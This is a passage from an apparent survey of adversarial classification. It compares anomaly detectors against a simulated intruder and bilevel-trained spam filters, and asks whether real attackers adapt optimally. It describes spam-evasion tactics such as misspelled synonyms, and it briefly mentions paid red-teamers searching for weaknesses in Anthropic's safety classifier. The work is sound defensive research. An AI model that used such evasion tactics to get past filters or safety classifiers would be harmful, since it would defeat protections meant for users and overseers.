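| Neural network of Petrova and colleagues | 58.75 | 146.69 | 40% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 51% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 40% |
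| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 46% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 57% |

The isolation forest and the neural network catch the best attacks against them equally often, but the best attack against the isolation forest is worth almost 50% more. The neural network does better because it inspects more often where an attack would bring a high reward.

The test favours the neural network in some respects. The network trained against the simulated attacker's exact reward function, which the standard detectors had no access to. The results also cover only an attacker who knows the detector. In the upload example, flagging the rarest events first worked better than the optimal classifier against an attacker who did not know the classifier, and a standard detector might have the same advantage here. However, the model makes the simulated attacker stronger than a real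 one by letting it produce any combination of the three features, even one that no real set of queries has.

Petrova and colleagues estimated the best attack by trying 30,000 random ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimate was always between 58.37 and 58.75. With only three features, 30,000 points cover the space fairly well (about 31 values per feature), so this estimate is more trustworthy than the one for 20 features. Random sampling could still miss a very narrow gap like the one in Šilhavý's experiment, however often they repeated it.

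### Bilevel learning

Other researchers have built the attacker's response into the training of ordinary classifiers. Training then becomes a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the learner minimises a loss that depends on the solution to the attacker's own optimisation problem. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) traces its model to work by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011. Brückner and Scheffer considered zero-sum models too pessimistic, as Dritsoula and colleagues later did, and gave their attacker a separate objective that included a penalty on the squared distance between the altered message and the original. With a convex loss, this penalty guarantees a single best response, so the learner can replace the attacker's problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy.

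*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) models spammers who replace a suspicious word with a synonym or a misspelling, such as "claerance" for "clearance". Each spammer starts from an ideal message and looks for the smallest change that gets it past the filter. They can send only a limited number of test messages, and they send the original if every disguise changes it too much. The learner minimises a weighted sum of the losses on legitimate mail and on disguised spam, plus a penalty that favours simple filters.

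An optimization program with a constraint for every possible disguise of every message would be far too large. Li and Vorobeychik grouped the spammers into 100 clusters and added disguises only as spammers used them against the current filter, much like a double-oracle method. They also found that filters facing such spammers should use more words than usual. Limiting a filter to the most informative words normally prevents overfitting, but it also makes the filter easier to evade.

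Benfield and colleagues drop the assumption that the attacker has a single best response. When several are tied, they adopt the pessimistic convention that the attacker picks the one worst for the classifier. The attacker generates messages at random and adjusts how often each word appears.

They tested the model on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million reviews of phones and accessories on Amazon, some of them fake. They trained on the oldest 2,000 items of each collection and tested on later years. On the emails, the new model was no better than ordinary logistic regression until 2001, and often worse, but it did better in later years. It also beat the model of Brückner and Scheffer from 2003 on, but only with some amounts of generated spam. The best amount was 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training data. With 25%, the model had the worst results in almost every year.

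Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, explain how a simulated spammer with too much freedom can harm training. They reworded a fake security warning slightly so that it evaded a simple filter but kept its meaning. A string of random letters evaded the filter even better, so an unrestricted simulated spammer would choose it, although a real spammer would gain nothing from sending it. They therefore required each altered message to stay similar to the original, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two messages' numerical representations. The cosine is 1 when both representations point in the same direction.

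The restricted model was better than the ordinary classifier in every test year and much less sensitive to its starting point than the unrestricted model. Of the three minimum similarity thresholds tested (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999), the loosest, 0.9, gave the lowest median score throughout. The comparison with the ordinary classifier uses the best setting for each year, but someone installing a filter would have to choose the setting before seeing the mail, so the advantage in practice may be smaller. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions, such as house prices based on details that an owner may misreport.

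In *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computing time. In each round, their method takes one small step towards the attacker's solution and then one for the classifier, rather than solving the attacker's problem in full. On an artificial problem with 1,000 variables for each side, it came very close to the known solution in under two seconds, while two older methods were still far off after 400 seconds. However, the theory requires the attacker's problem to be convex, and finding the best attack on a neural network generally isn't a convex problem.

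They also trained spam filters on 500 emails from one collection and tested them on that collection and three others. The table shows the average accuracy over the four collections for one of the two loss functions they tried.

| Training collection | Ordinary filter | Bilevel, earlier method | Bilevel, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 81.0% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| TREC 2007 | 57.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
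| Enron | 72.3% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| LingSpam | 57.1% | 64.6% | 75.0% |

With the other loss function, the new method beat the ordinary filter by between 6 and 20 percentage points.

### What a false-positive limit would add

These bilevel models penalize errors but set no limit on false positives, and most of the reported scores don't show how many the classifiers produce. In both spam studies, Benfield and colleagues use the P₄ score, which treats the two kinds of error symmetrically. On 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages, a filter that blocks 1% of the legitimate mail and misses 15% of the spam has a P₄ score of 0.92. A filter that blocks 15% of the legitimate mail and misses 1% of the spam gets the same score, but most people would find it unusable.

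The accuracy figures from Cao and colleagues put a lower bound on how much legitimate mail the filters blocked. According to *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, only 481 of the 2,893 messages in LingSpam are spam. The ordinary filter trained on TREC 2007 classified only 16.6% of LingSpam correctly, so even if it missed all the spam, it must have blocked at least 80% of the legitimate mail. The new method raised accuracy to 50.5%, but by the same reasoning it still blocked at least 39%, so both filters were far above a 5% limit.

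A limit would also make the comparisons more meaningful, because all the filters could be held to the same false-positive rate and compared only on how much spam they catch. Adding one shouldn't require a new theory, because whether a filter meets the limit depends only on the filter and on legitimate mail. The limit therefore belongs in the learner's problem, and a multiplier like that of Petrova and colleagues could enforce it during training. Raising the filter's threshold after training would be simpler, but spammers would respond to the new threshold, and the filter might no longer be the best one.

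The bilevel methods described here also produce a single fixed classifier. In the upload example, a fixed classifier does much worse than a randomised one under the 5% false-positive limit.

### Do real attackers best-respond?

The DNS test uses real harmless traffic but a simulated attacker, so it shows only how much an intruder could gain. The emails and reviews tell us more about how attackers behave, because people wrote them. Logistic regression trained on the oldest emails got steadily worse at classifying later ones, as one would expect if spammers keep adapting. Its performance declined less on the Amazon reviews, and Benfield and colleagues suggest that people who write fake reviews may have made less effort to change their methods.

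This evidence is indirect, because the spammers were trying to get past the filters of their own time and never encountered the ones in the experiments. Spam also changes because the products and frauds behind it change, and legitimate mail changes too. The tests by Cao and colleagues are indirect for the same reasons, and much of the difficulty in them comes from moving between collections of very different mail.

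In the experiments, the filters did best when the simulated spammer could make only very small changes or produce only a small share of the spam. If real spammers fully exploited every weakness, preparing for a more powerful spammer should have improved the results, so real spammers may change their messages less than a best response would require. But the simulated changes may also have gone in the wrong direction, since a set of numbers that evades a filter doesn't necessarily correspond to any message a person could write.

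Searching for weaknesses also takes effort. Li and Vorobeychik limit the number of test messages because each test means sending out a real batch of spam. The people hired to get past Anthropic's older safety classifier were trying hard to find the best attack, but they found only about one serious weakness per 53,000 attempts. An attacker with few attempts will often have to settle for an attack that is worse than the best one.

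A more direct test would change a detector and observe how the same attackers react. For example, a company could inspect large uploads at different rates in different parts of its network. In the upload example, where the monitor inspects 47% of medium uploads, the model predicts that intruders who know the rates send only large uploads if the monitor inspects fewer than 74% of them, and only medium ones if it inspects more. A gradual shift from large to medium uploads as the inspection rate rises would mean that intruders respond to the detector but either don't know the rates exactly or don't always choose the best attack.

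The limit of 2.63 holds for any intruder with the assumed rewards, however badly that intruder chooses. But a defender who commits to inspecting large uploads slightly more often, to steer intruders towards medium ones, relies on intruders noticing a difference of about one percentage point.
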